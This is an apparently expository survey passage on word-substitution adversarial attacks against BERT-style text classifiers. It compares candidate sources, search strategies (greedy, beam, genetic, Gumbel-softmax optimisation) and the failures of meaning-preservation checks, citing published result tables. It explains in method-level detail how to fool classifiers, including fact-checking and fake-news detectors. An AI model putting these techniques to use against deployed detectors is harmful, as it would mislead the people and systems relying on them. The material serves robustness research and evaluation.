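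Leaving the word visible also saves computation, because one run of BERT gives suggestions for every position in the text, while hiding words one at a time takes a run for each. Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into pieces. With 48 suggestions per piece, a two-piece word has 48 × 48 = 2,304 possible replacements, which BERT-Attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns them.

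CLARE, published in 2021, hides words as BAE does but can use the blank in three ways. It can replace a word ("hire skilled sales rep"), insert one ("hire experienced local sales rep"), or merge two neighbouring words into one ("sales rep" becomes "salespeople"). For each position, CLARE considers only operations that a masked model scores as probable and a sentence-comparison model scores as similar enough, and it picks the one that most lowers the victim's probability for the true label. It then applies the chosen operations, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes.

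An insertion keeps all the original words, but it can change the meaning as much as any replacement. For example, filling a blank before "mature" could produce "who are hardly mature enough". Merging words can also change the meaning by removing information, for example if "sales rep" becomes "people".

Wang and colleagues instead found their replacements for "experienced" by comparing vectors from BERT. They collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of many common words and stored the vector that BERT computes for the word in each sentence. Unlike an ordinary word embedding, this vector depends on the surrounding words. To attack a new text, they compute the vector of the word in its sentence, find the nearest stored vectors, and keep the words that appear often enough among them.

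This method looks for words used in a similar way to the original, rather than words that would fill the gap it leaves. It separated the two uses of "experienced", offering "skilled" and "trained" for the adjective and "encountered" and "saw" for the verb. But words used in similar ways don't always have similar meanings. The paper's plot of neighbouring words also places "supervised" near the adjective and "participated" near the verb.

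### Do contextual candidates make a stronger attack?

Wang and colleagues compared WordNet synonyms with contextual neighbours, using the same victim model and search method for both. Their WordNet list is fixed because it keeps only synonyms that match a word's most frequent part of speech, whatever the word's role in the sentence. The table gives success rates for attacks on Yelp review rating and natural language inference, with the share of words changed in brackets. An attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

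| Task and victim | WordNet synonyms | Contextual neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings, BERT | 84.6% (6.7%) | 91.3% (4.7%) |
| Yelp ratings, LSTM | 47.9% (10.4%) | 67.3% (15.1%) |
| Inference, BERT | 53.8% (14.8%) | 90.2% (15.3%) |
| Inference, LSTM | 40.7% (21.4%) | 76.5% (30.9%) |
| Inference, transfer to DeBERTa (large) | 82.1% (22.1%) | 80.3% (27.6%) |
| Inference, transfer to DeBERTa (largest) | 86.8% (22.3%) | 80.6% (27.6%) |

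Contextual neighbours did better than WordNet substitutes in all four direct attacks, and on inference the gain was more than 35 points. Some of the gain may come from having more candidates rather than better ones, because WordNet has none for many words. In inference, a neighbour that is related but not synonymous can also change the correct answer, in which case the classifier should change its label.

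The last two rows show results for texts that the researchers created to fool BERT and then tested on DeBERTa, a newer model that the attacks had not queried. The contextual lists had no advantage on DeBERTa, although attacks using them changed more words. A larger choice of candidates probably helps an attack most when it can search for weaknesses in the specific model it targets.

Abdelnabi and Fritz found a similar advantage for contextual candidates when they attacked an automated fact-checking system. The system retrieves sentences from Wikipedia and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or provide too little information. They altered up to five evidence sentences per claim and left the claim unchanged. They tested both BERT-Attack and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, which took replacements from each word's nearest neighbours in a fixed embedding space.

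| Claims | Accuracy, no attack | Fixed neighbours | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence | 89.0% | 68.9% | 50.7% |
| Refuted by the evidence | 71.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% |

BERT-Attack did about twice as much damage as the other attack to both kinds of claim. However, the two attacks used different search methods and tuned their changes on different substitute models, one based on RoBERTa and the other on BERT. The attacker wanted to hide evidence, so the altered sentences didn't have to keep their meaning. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that BERT-Attack sometimes broke up a sentence by replacing an important word with a comma or full stop. Punctuation can have a fairly high probability under a masked model, but it would never appear in a thesaurus as a synonym. The system also retrieved only 30.3 percent of the sentences altered by BERT-Attack, compared with 42.1 percent for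 the other attack, so part of the damage came from the system failing to find the evidence.

BERT-Attack and TextFooler can also be compared on ordinary classification. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) lists BERT-Attack's results against BERT classifiers. These are probably the same classifiers used in the TextFooler experiments, because their accuracy before the attack matches to the decimal. The paper also gives results for its own attack, Dynamic Contextual Perturbation (DCP). Each table cell shows accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the number of queries per text.

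| Texts (accuracy before) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (94.2%) | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 | 6.7%, 8.6%, 154 |
| Long film reviews (90.9%) | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 | 7.4%, 2.7%, 347 |
| Fake-news detection (97.8%) | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 | 11.4%, 0.9%, 943 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy two to four points more than TextFooler, but it needed fewer changes and, on the longer texts, at most half the queries. On fake news it changed about one word in a hundred, compared with more than one in ten for TextFooler. A less restricted replacement can do more damage per swap, as "Linux" did in the single-word attack. On news, BERT-Attack's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.63 to the originals, whereas TextFooler uses a similarity threshold to rule out texts that differ too much from the originals.

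The results for DCP look even better, but there are reasons to doubt them. Waghela and colleagues present it as an attack that adapts to sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. In the implementation they describe, the attack uses the gradient to select important words, then collects synonyms from every WordNet sense of each word, regardless of the sentence. For "experienced", these include the verbs "undergo" and "know". Replacements from such a list seem unlikely to keep news texts at a similarity of 0.94, far above BERT-Attack's 0.63.

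The paper's formula for balancing damage against readability also has a sign error. It adds the distance between the original and altered texts to the loss that the attack tries to raise, instead of subtracting it, and so rewards texts that differ more from the original. The comparison with PWWS also seems to use copied numbers, because the shares of words changed are identical to those that Ren and colleagues reported in 2019, and the accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points.

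Contextual candidates do not always beat a fixed list. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on news texts, BAE succeeded far less often than TextFooler, which uses a fixed list, while CLARE did better than both. BAE and CLARE both use a masked language model to fill a blank, so the gap between them must come from other parts of the attacks, such as CLARE's insertions and merges or their search methods.

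### When the word fits but the meaning changes

A masked language model can reverse a sentence's meaning when it chooses a replacement. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I … you", where the model may fill the blank with "love" or "hate". Sentiment classification is especially prone to this error because the words that matter most to the label often have opposites that fit the sentence equally well.

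Leaving the word visible reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues observed that BERT-Attack sometimes replaces words with their antonyms, and they link its large changes in meaning to its 48 candidates per word. Their own combined lists, which also include misspellings and WordNet synonyms, average about 12 candidates per word. When querying a BERT classifier, BERT-Attack succeeded more often than their method, which they attribute to its longer lists. A high success rate can therefore come partly from accepting worse candidates.

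Liu and colleagues attack models that match pictures with captions, and they return to counter-fitted vectors to replace words in the caption. They accept any word whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.4. If the original has no counter-fitted vector, they use up to ten of BERT-Attack's suggestions instead. They then try every permitted single-word change and keep the caption that a substitute model scores as least similar to the picture.

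So in most cases the candidate list is again fixed, and the sentence and picture affect only which candidate is chosen. The threshold is much looser than TextFooler's 0.7, and the method as described has no part-of-speech check to remove candidates that suit another use of the word. If a caption contains "experienced", "encountered" could return to the list.

On one collection of photographs, with different models as substitute and victim, the attack displaced the correct caption from first place for 73.0 percent of the pictures, compared with 49.7 percent for the best earlier attack. But it changes the pictures as well as the captions, and most of its new techniques concern the pictures. Liu and colleagues report that removing the counter-fitted vectors weakened the attack. This is evidence that the vectors help the attack succeed, but not that they preserve meaning. They may help simply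 by supplying more candidates, since the attack accepts every word above a loose threshold instead of only ten.

An attacker can also get candidates from a large language model that follows instructions, by giving it the whole sentence, pointing to "experienced", and asking for single words that keep the meaning, tense and tone. Because the prompt includes both the original word and its context, the model has the information to reject "inexperienced" as well as "encountered". It can also suggest words that no thesaurus lists. The attacker would still have to check the suggestions, because the model may not follow the instruction to preserve meaning, and would need the victim's scores or gradients to find out which suggestion does harm.

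There is some evidence that language models can write good candidates. In the survey by Vladika and colleagues, people who could see the original word mostly preferred a language-model method's replacements to those of human annotators, but the survey did not test the replacements on a victim classifier. Closer synonyms might well make weaker attacks, since removing candidates that change the meaning leaves fewer that might flip the label. The attacker would also have to generate new text at every position, whereas BERT-Attack gets its candidates for the whole text from one run of a much smaller model.

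## How do attacks choose among several replacements at several positions?

An attack that swaps one word at a time can miss a pair of swaps that work only together. Suppose the true label leads the next label by 3 points and the attacker may make two swaps. Swap c reduces the lead by 1 point, whatever else changes. Swaps a and b, at two other positions, each reduce it by 0.5 points alone, but together they reduce it by 4.

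A greedy search makes whichever swap helps most at each step, so it replaces word c first. Then replacing either a or b brings the total reduction to only 1.5, which is not enough to change the label. Replacing both a and b instead would have changed it.

A classifier could behave this way if a review calls a film "gripping" and "moving" and either word is enough for a positive label. Replacing one word has little effect while the other remains. Gradients don't solve the problem, because the first-order estimate adds the effects of separate swaps and omits the 3 points that come from combining them. With a limit of three swaps, the greedy search would succeed after making all three, one more than necessary.

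### When greedy search comes close to the best

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, looked for conditions under which greedy search can't fall far short of the best attack. They define f(S) as the highest score the attacker can give the target label by changing only words at the positions in a set S. Finding the best set of at most m positions is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method always finds it.

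Greedy search does have a guarantee if f is submodular, which means that changing a position never adds more after other positions have changed than it did before. Formally, for any set X contained in a set Y, and any position p outside Y,

f(X ∪ {p}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {p}) − f(Y).

The opening example breaks this rule, because swap b is worth 0.5 points on its own and 3.5 points after a.

When the diminishing-returns rule holds, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest gain possible with m positions. At each step, changing all m positions of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those positions closes at least 1/m of the gap, and greedy search picks a position at least as good. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of its original size, which is less than 1/e.

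The guarantee applies only to the score, so greedy search can still fail to change the label. For example, if the best pair of swaps reduces a 3-point lead by 3.5 points, greedy search might reduce it by only 2.7 and leave the label unchanged. The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the best combination of replacements for every set of positions it considers, but most greedy attacks never revisit a replacement once they have chosen it.

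Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of network. In the convolutional kind, filters respond to short windows of words and the network keeps each filter's strongest response. The windows must not overlap, the final weights can't be negative, and no swap may weaken a filter's response. Returns diminish because a new window adds nothing unless its response exceeds the current strongest one. The last condition rules out swaps that remove evidence, for which returns can increase. For example, if a filter responds to praise, the attacker may have to change both "gripping" and "moving" to suppress its response.

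Even these conditions don't seem strict enough when a window holds two or more words. Suppose one window gives a response of 1.5 and a second gives 0, and two available swaps would each raise the second window's response by 1. Either swap alone leaves the maximum at 1.5, but together they raise it to 2, so each swap adds more to the maximum after the other has been made.

The other kind is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and gradually flattens out. In such a network, the best replacement at a position doesn't depend on the other words, so one fixed replacement per word would be enough. The theorem doesn't cover the LSTM in the paper's experiments, because it has 512 memory units.

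Lei and colleagues use an attack that finds the five positions with the largest gradients, runs the classifier on every combination of replacements there, keeps the best version and repeats. They compared it with a search that changes one word at a time. Both searches used the same candidate lists and could change up to 20 percent of the words. Against a convolutional network, the combined search succeeded on 45.4 percent of news articles and the one-at-a-time search on 28.4 percent. On emails the rates were 45.3 and 24.9 percent, and on Yelp reviews they were 55.9 and 45.0 percent.

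Interactions between swaps may explain only part of this gain. The network included dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and Lei and colleagues suggest that the resulting noise hid the small effects of single swaps.

### Keeping several versions

Beam search keeps the best few altered texts at each step instead of only one. In the opening example, a beam of two keeps c and either a or b after the first step, then finds the successful pair at the second. This works only if a or b is kept after the first step. If ten other swaps each reduced the lead by 0.6 points, a beam of ten would keep c and nine of those swaps, and discard both a and b.

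Wider searches need many more queries. Suppose a text has 20 words with eight candidates each. TextFooler's method ranks the positions once, with 20 queries, and then tries each word's candidates, for at most 180 queries. A full greedy search tries every candidate at every remaining position before each change and can take 1,680 queries, while a beam search of width eight can take about 12,000.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. It picks parents at random, favouring texts that the classifier is closer to misclassifying, and builds each child from words of both parents. It then replaces a random word in the child with that word's most damaging candidate. If one parent contains a and the other contains b, and each word is equally likely to come from either parent, a quarter of their children contain both on average. Because the algorithm picks parents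 at random, a and b can stay in the population even though c looks better at first.

Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues applied to word substitution in 2020, also keeps a population of texts. It changes each text at random and also copies in words from that text's best earlier version and from the best version found in the whole population.

### Starting from a heavily changed text

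An attacker who sees only labels can start from a misclassified text and restore original words as long as the label stays wrong. With a, b and c all swapped, the lead has fallen by 5 points and the label is wrong. Restoring the original word in place of c leaves a reduction of 4, so the label stays wrong. Restoring either of the others as well would leave a reduction of only 0.5 and make the label correct again, so the search stops with a and b swapped, the pair that greedy search missed.

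Restoring words can also leave more changes than necessary. Suppose another swap, d, could change the label on its own. If the search happened to undo d first, it would still end with two changes, a and b.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SSPAttack*, use this approach in four steps.

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong label.
2. Try restoring each changed word separately. Then restore words in order of how much this increases similarity to the original text, for as long as the label stays wrong.
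3. For the replacements that remain, look for synonyms closer to the original words that still keep the label wrong. To save queries, test a few random synonyms and then search near one that works.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, and return the misclassified version most similar to the original.

On news articles, the random replacements alone reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0 to 2.8 percent. Most of the search therefore goes into reducing the changes to the text. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with a genetic algorithm and with TextHoaxer, which estimates gradients from the labels. All three started from the same random replacements, so they lowered the classifier's accuracy by the same amount. In the final news texts, their attack had changed 10.1 percent of the words, compared with 13.3 percent for the genetic algorithm and 15.4 percent for TextHoaxer. On long film reviews,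 the shares were 2.5, 3.4 and 4.9 percent, in the same order.

### Comparisons with equal candidate lists

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers proposing a new search often change the candidates or constraints too, so their success rates don't show whether the search itself is better. It compares the main searches using the same candidates and constraints, and lets each search change a word only once.

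The table shows some of their results against BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. HowNet is a database that describes words by their units of meaning.

| Search | Yelp reviews, WordNet | Short film reviews, WordNet | Short film reviews, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in random order | 53.9% (118) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
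| Positions ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% (238) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Positions ranked as in PWWS | 58.2% (395) | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |
| Full greedy search | 63.2% (1,480) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam of eight | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

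Beam search that kept eight versions of the text at each step, instead of the one that greedy search keeps, raised the success rate by 0.2 to 6.4 points across all 15 combinations of classifier, task and candidate list. A small beam therefore seldom succeeds where greedy search fails. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement tends to add less when more words have already been replaced. Particle swarm search beat greedy search by 11.7 points on Yelp reviews with WordNet candidates, but it used about 20 times as many queries.

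Success rates probably understate the harm done by bad early choices. The comparison did not directly limit the number of changed words, so a greedy search that began with c could still go on to a and b. On Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully, using WordNet candidates, ranking by deletion changed 9.4 percent of the words, full greedy search changed 4.8 percent, and the beam of eight changed 4.5 percent.

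Yoo and colleagues also varied the number of queries allowed per text. On both kinds of review, searches that rank the positions once did well with few queries, but greedy and beam search did better as the limit rose. On inference, where the texts are short, ranking the words often didn't help enough to justify the extra queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or low query limits, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

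The choice of candidate replacements affected the success rate more than the search method did. Against BERT on short film reviews, a beam search of width eight succeeded 21.8 percent of the time with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, 65.8 percent with WordNet and 81.2 percent with HowNet. The similarity checks also differed somewhat between the three sources, so the candidates may not account for the whole gap.

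### Beam and genetic attacks in 2025 and 2026

The beam search of Fazla and colleagues can replace a word, delete it or leave it unchanged. It usually continues until it has found ten misclassified versions, then returns the one most similar to the original.

One test of beam width used 30 propaganda-detection texts and a RoBERTa classifier already trained to resist attacks. A beam of 10 succeeded on 93 percent of the texts with 531 queries per text, and a beam of 20 succeeded on all of them with 1,334. Widening the beam to 100 took 16,500 queries and only raised the similarity score from 0.56 to 0.63. The number of candidates per word grew along with the beam, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of beam width.

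On the full set of propaganda texts, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time against this classifier, compared with 32 percent for BERT-Attack. But it used 10,287 queries per text, while BERT-Attack used 118, and the texts it produced were less similar to the originals. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show how much the beam search itself contributed.

Many texts didn't need a search over combinations. The counts given by Fazla and colleagues imply that the attack changed only one word in about 36 percent of the 6,503 texts where it succeeded, although they call this the majority. The search also often chose the same words, inserting "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, even though it chose replacements separately for each text. Similarly, in the single-word attack, inserting "Linux" changed the label of many different news items.

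Singh and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacements. Each text in the first population starts with up to five random changes. To replace a word, the algorithm finds candidates near a vector estimated from up to four words on either side, and picks the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong label.

Against BERT on short film reviews, the attack lowered accuracy from 84.2 to 19.5 percent, while BAE lowered it to 36.5 percent. On AG News, the attack lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 73.2 percent, while BAE lowered it to 81.6 percent. The attack changed more words than BAE did (20.7 versus 13.7 percent in the reviews and 12.3 versus 7.3 percent in the news) and used roughly twice as many queries. It also had no part-of-speech or similarity limit, so some of its advantage may come from looser constraints.

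### Optimising probabilities before choosing words

An attacker who can compute the classifier's gradients can adjust all positions at once. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which optimises a probability for every possible token at every position and chooses actual tokens only at the end.

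For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attack uses a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns. The softmax function turns row i into probabilities:

πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ).

The attack optimises a new matrix for every text, with one row for each position, so two occurrences of "terrible" can get different replacements. In each row, the entry for the original token starts at 12 or 15 and the others start at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the original token then has a starting probability of about 84 or 99 percent, respectively.

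To run the classifier on these probabilities, the attack gives it a mixed embedding at each position, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j).

If a word with embedding (1, 0) has a probability of 0.6 and a word with embedding (0, 1) has 0.4, the mixture is (0.6, 0.4). The mixture changes smoothly with Θ, so the attacker can compute gradients. But the classifier could misread the mixture and still read both real words correctly. The attack therefore replaces π with random vectors that lie closer to single tokens, using the Gumbel-softmax formula:

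π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T).

Each g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest total, Θ + g, would select each token with exactly its probability in π, but this choice gives no useful gradient. The formula instead gives every token a weight, and a lower temperature T shifts more of the weight to the token with the largest total. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, the first gets 73 percent of the weight when T = 1 and more than 99.99 percent when T = 0.1.

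The attack then minimises

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, π̃)),

where E is an average over random draws.

- **ℓ is the adversarial loss.** It equals max(s(true label) − s(best wrong label) + κ, 0), so it reaches zero once a wrong label leads by κ.
- **NLL measures fluency.** It is the negative log probability that a language model gives the text. For a mixture, the attack averages over the possible tokens.
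- **R measures similarity to the original text x.** It uses BERTScore, which matches each original token to the most similar token in the altered text. The comparison uses vectors that depend on context and gives rare tokens more weight.

Guo and colleagues run 100 optimisation steps with ten random draws per step. Two terms in their objective penalise awkward or dissimilar texts but don't rule them out, so any token can replace any other if it reduces the adversarial loss enough.

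The opening example shows how this can find a useful pair. If swaps a and b occur independently with probabilities p and q, they reduce the lead by an average of

0.5p + 0.5q + 3pq.

Raising p, the probability of a, improves the score at a rate of 0.5 + 3q, where q is the probability of b. Raising the probability of c always improves it at a rate of 1, so c looks better at first, but a is better once q exceeds 1/6. Optimising all positions together lets a and b reinforce each other. But if the penalties subtracted 0.6 points for each swap, neither p nor q would start to rise from zero, and the attack would still miss the pair.

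After the optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. It chooses the token at each position independently. If swaps a and b, at different positions, each have a probability of 50 percent, a quarter of the draws contain both and half contain only one. The matrix can't represent "both or neither", so the attack must give both swaps a high probability to produce the pair reliably.

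The fluency term visibly changes the replacements. In one news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack with the term turned "European Commission" into "eurozone Union" and "accession talks with Turkey" into "accession talks with Barcelona". Without the term, the attack produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

With full access to BERT, the attack lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on AG News, from 97.3 to 4.7 percent on Yelp reviews, and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on long film reviews. Guo and colleagues compare the AG News result with that of BERT-Attack, which lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 10.6 percent. BERT-Attack had access only to the victim model's scores, so the comparison doesn't show that optimising probabilities is a better search method.

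The comparison is fairer when the texts are optimised against a GPT-2 classifier and then tested on BERT. The attacker can keep drawing texts from the same matrix until BERT misclassifies one, and needs to see only BERT's predicted labels. This reduced accuracy on AG News to 8.8 percent with an average of 107 queries, while BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6 percent with 213. On Yelp, accuracy fell to 2.6 percent with 43 queries, compared with 5.1 percent and 273 queries for BERT-Attack. These counts exclude the optimisation against GPT-2, and the attacker also needs suitable data to train that classifier.

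The comparison with other attacks is still rough. The query counts for BERT-Attack and TextFooler on AG News match those reported for the earlier BERT classifier with 94.2 percent accuracy, so Guo and colleagues may have copied these results. Their table shows BAE reducing BERT's accuracy on AG News to 13.0 percent, whereas Singh and colleagues report 81.6 percent. Both papers used BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library with almost the same original accuracy, so an attack's settings can evidently affect the results more than the choice of attack.

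Texts sampled from the GPT-2 matrices also fooled other classifiers. On AG News, they reduced the accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, from 94.7 to 7.5 percent and RoBERTa's from 94.7 to 10.7 percent. Although each matrix belongs to one text, it seems to capture weaknesses that several classifiers share.

### Learning from many texts

Optimising or searching separately for every text repeats much of the work. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, avoid this by learning which swaps tend to work. For each of 200 common words, they repeatedly attacked film reviews containing that word and scored the successful swaps. Swaps scored higher if they lowered the classifier's confidence and often changed labels, and lower if they changed the meaning. They built one dictionary of swaps for positive texts and another for negative ones.

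To attack a new text, the method applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label changes or it has tried 30, then undoes any that weren't necessary. It succeeded 99.70 percent of the time with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30 percent fewer than TextFooler. This average excludes queries from the attacks used to build the dictionaries. The swaps are fixed because their scores don't depend on the new text, but the query results determine how many swaps the final text keeps.

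The dictionary of swaps that made positive texts negative, when reversed, overlapped by only 5.37 percent with the dictionary of swaps that made negative texts positive. With an additive classifier, reversing a swap always reverses its effect. The classifier could still be additive despite the low overlap, because the method collected swaps mainly for common words. It could easily collect the swap from "brilliant" to "brainy" but would have few chances to collect the reverse.

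An attack can also learn a policy, a procedure that takes the current text and chooses a swap. The Gumbel attack of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) uses the Gumbel-softmax formula to train neural networks that choose positions and replacements. Once trained, the networks can process a new text without a separate search. GBDA uses the same formula to optimise a matrix for a single text, and must repeat the optimisation for each new text.

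In *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, Maimon and Rokach (2022) use reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns by trial and error which choices succeed. They train one policy on many texts and apply it to new ones, and report that as few as 500 training texts were enough for it to generalise. The policy is universal because every text shares it, but it can choose different replacements for the same word. In the earlier example, it could learn to replace "decent" with "superb" after "the original was" and with "passable" in "a decent thriller", which a table with one replacement per word cannot do.

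## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

A film review in a standard test collection says that a film "rivals the top japanese animations of recent vintage". BERT-Attack replaced "top" with "bottom". A classifier that labels the altered sentence negative is right, so the attack has exposed no error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, along with one from BAE, which changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate". That swap also changes the meaning, but the sentence is still praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong.

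An altered text exposes a classifier's error only if its correct label stays the same, which is a weaker condition than keeping the meaning. A text that keeps its meaning normally keeps its label too, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

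### What the candidate lists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *How Far Are We from Real Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, started from news texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. For each word the attack had changed, they built three lists of 30 candidate replacements: the word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, BERT's predictions with the word hidden, and BERT's predictions with the word visible. They used WordNet to sort the candidates into five classes.

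- **Matched sense:** a synonym for the sense the word has in this sentence, such as "commend".
- **Mismatched sense:** a synonym for another of the word's senses, such as "urge", which suits a travel agent who recommends staying at home.
- **Another form of the word:** "recommends" or "recommendation".
- **Antonym:** a word with the opposite meaning.
- **Other:** everything else.

The counter-fitted lists contained the most synonyms, but only about one candidate in 30 was a synonym, usually for the wrong sense. Both kinds of BERT list averaged less than one synonym for the right sense and occasionally included antonyms. Nearly all the remaining candidates were classed as "other". For "team" in a headline about a private space team, the counter-fitted neighbours included "squad" but also "appliance" and "computers".

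An attack uses only some of its candidate words, so Chiang and Lee also classified the swaps that attacks made in news texts to fool BERT.

| Attack | Matched sense | Mismatched sense | Another form | Antonym | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, so most of its swaps are synonyms of some kind, but it does not account for the sense each word has in the sentence. It changed 6.4 words per text on average, and only about one of those was replaced by a synonym that matched its sense. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of matching synonyms as 20.2 percent for the same 26,600 swaps, which makes little difference. A program guessed the sense of each word, so some swaps are probably misclassified.

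The "other" class also includes words that aren't wrong. One of BERT's suggestions for "sets", in the headline about the team that sets a launch date, was "announces". It suits the headline but would probably count as "other", because WordNet doesn't treat the two verbs as synonyms. Chiang and Lee say that a valid swap must at least be a WordNet synonym. That is too strict if the aim is only to keep the label, and the people who judged replacements for Lee, Donahue and colleagues accepted many words that a thesaurus lacked.

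### What the automatic checks miss

Most attacks filter their candidates, so a poor list would matter less if the filters worked. Chiang and Lee tested whether a minimum word similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings can separate synonyms of the right sense from each kind of bad candidate. On their scale, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 for antonyms and at least 0.900 for random words, so the filter works well on both. For synonyms of the wrong sense it was only 0.627. For other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove real synonyms before it removes ungrammatical forms.

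An encoder model measures sentence similarity by turning each text into a single vector and comparing the vectors. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news text with random common words, and the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set the minimum at 0.85 or lower. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Because the original and altered texts share most of their words, the encoder gives them similar vectors whatever the changed words mean.

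Grammar checkers apply hand-written rules and some statistics. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool, a widely used free checker, on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text. For example, it did not flag "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", where the original had "won".

Researchers also use perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text of n words:

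perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | the words before it)).

Because the formula averages over the text, an improbable word raises perplexity less in a longer text. If a swap makes one word e⁵ (about 148) times less probable and affects no other word, perplexity rises by a factor of e^(5/n), an increase of 28 percent in a 20-word text and 2.5 percent in a 200-word text. Perplexity also doesn't measure similarity to the original, so replacing "top" with "bottom" does not raise it if "bottom" is as likely as "top" under the model.

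Texts with similar perplexity can also differ in how many grammatical errors they contain. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) includes a comparison of particle swarm search and greedy search on long film reviews. The two methods produced texts with almost equal perplexity, 114.0 and 112.8, but grammatical errors rose by 8.1 percent with particle swarm search and 5.2 percent with greedy search.

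### Tightening the limits on two synonym attacks

Human judgement is the usual standard because automatic checks miss so much, but the result depends on how researchers phrase the question. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they differ by a few words. They therefore asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. Texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

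In one of its failures, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Judges who saw a mixture of original and altered short reviews of films correctly identified which were which 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

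The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter limits. They used human ratings to set the similarity thresholds at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced an error LanguageTool could find. The table gives the results against BERT before and after these changes.

| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Attack success rate |
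|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Inference, SNLI collection | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Inference, MultiNLI collection | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

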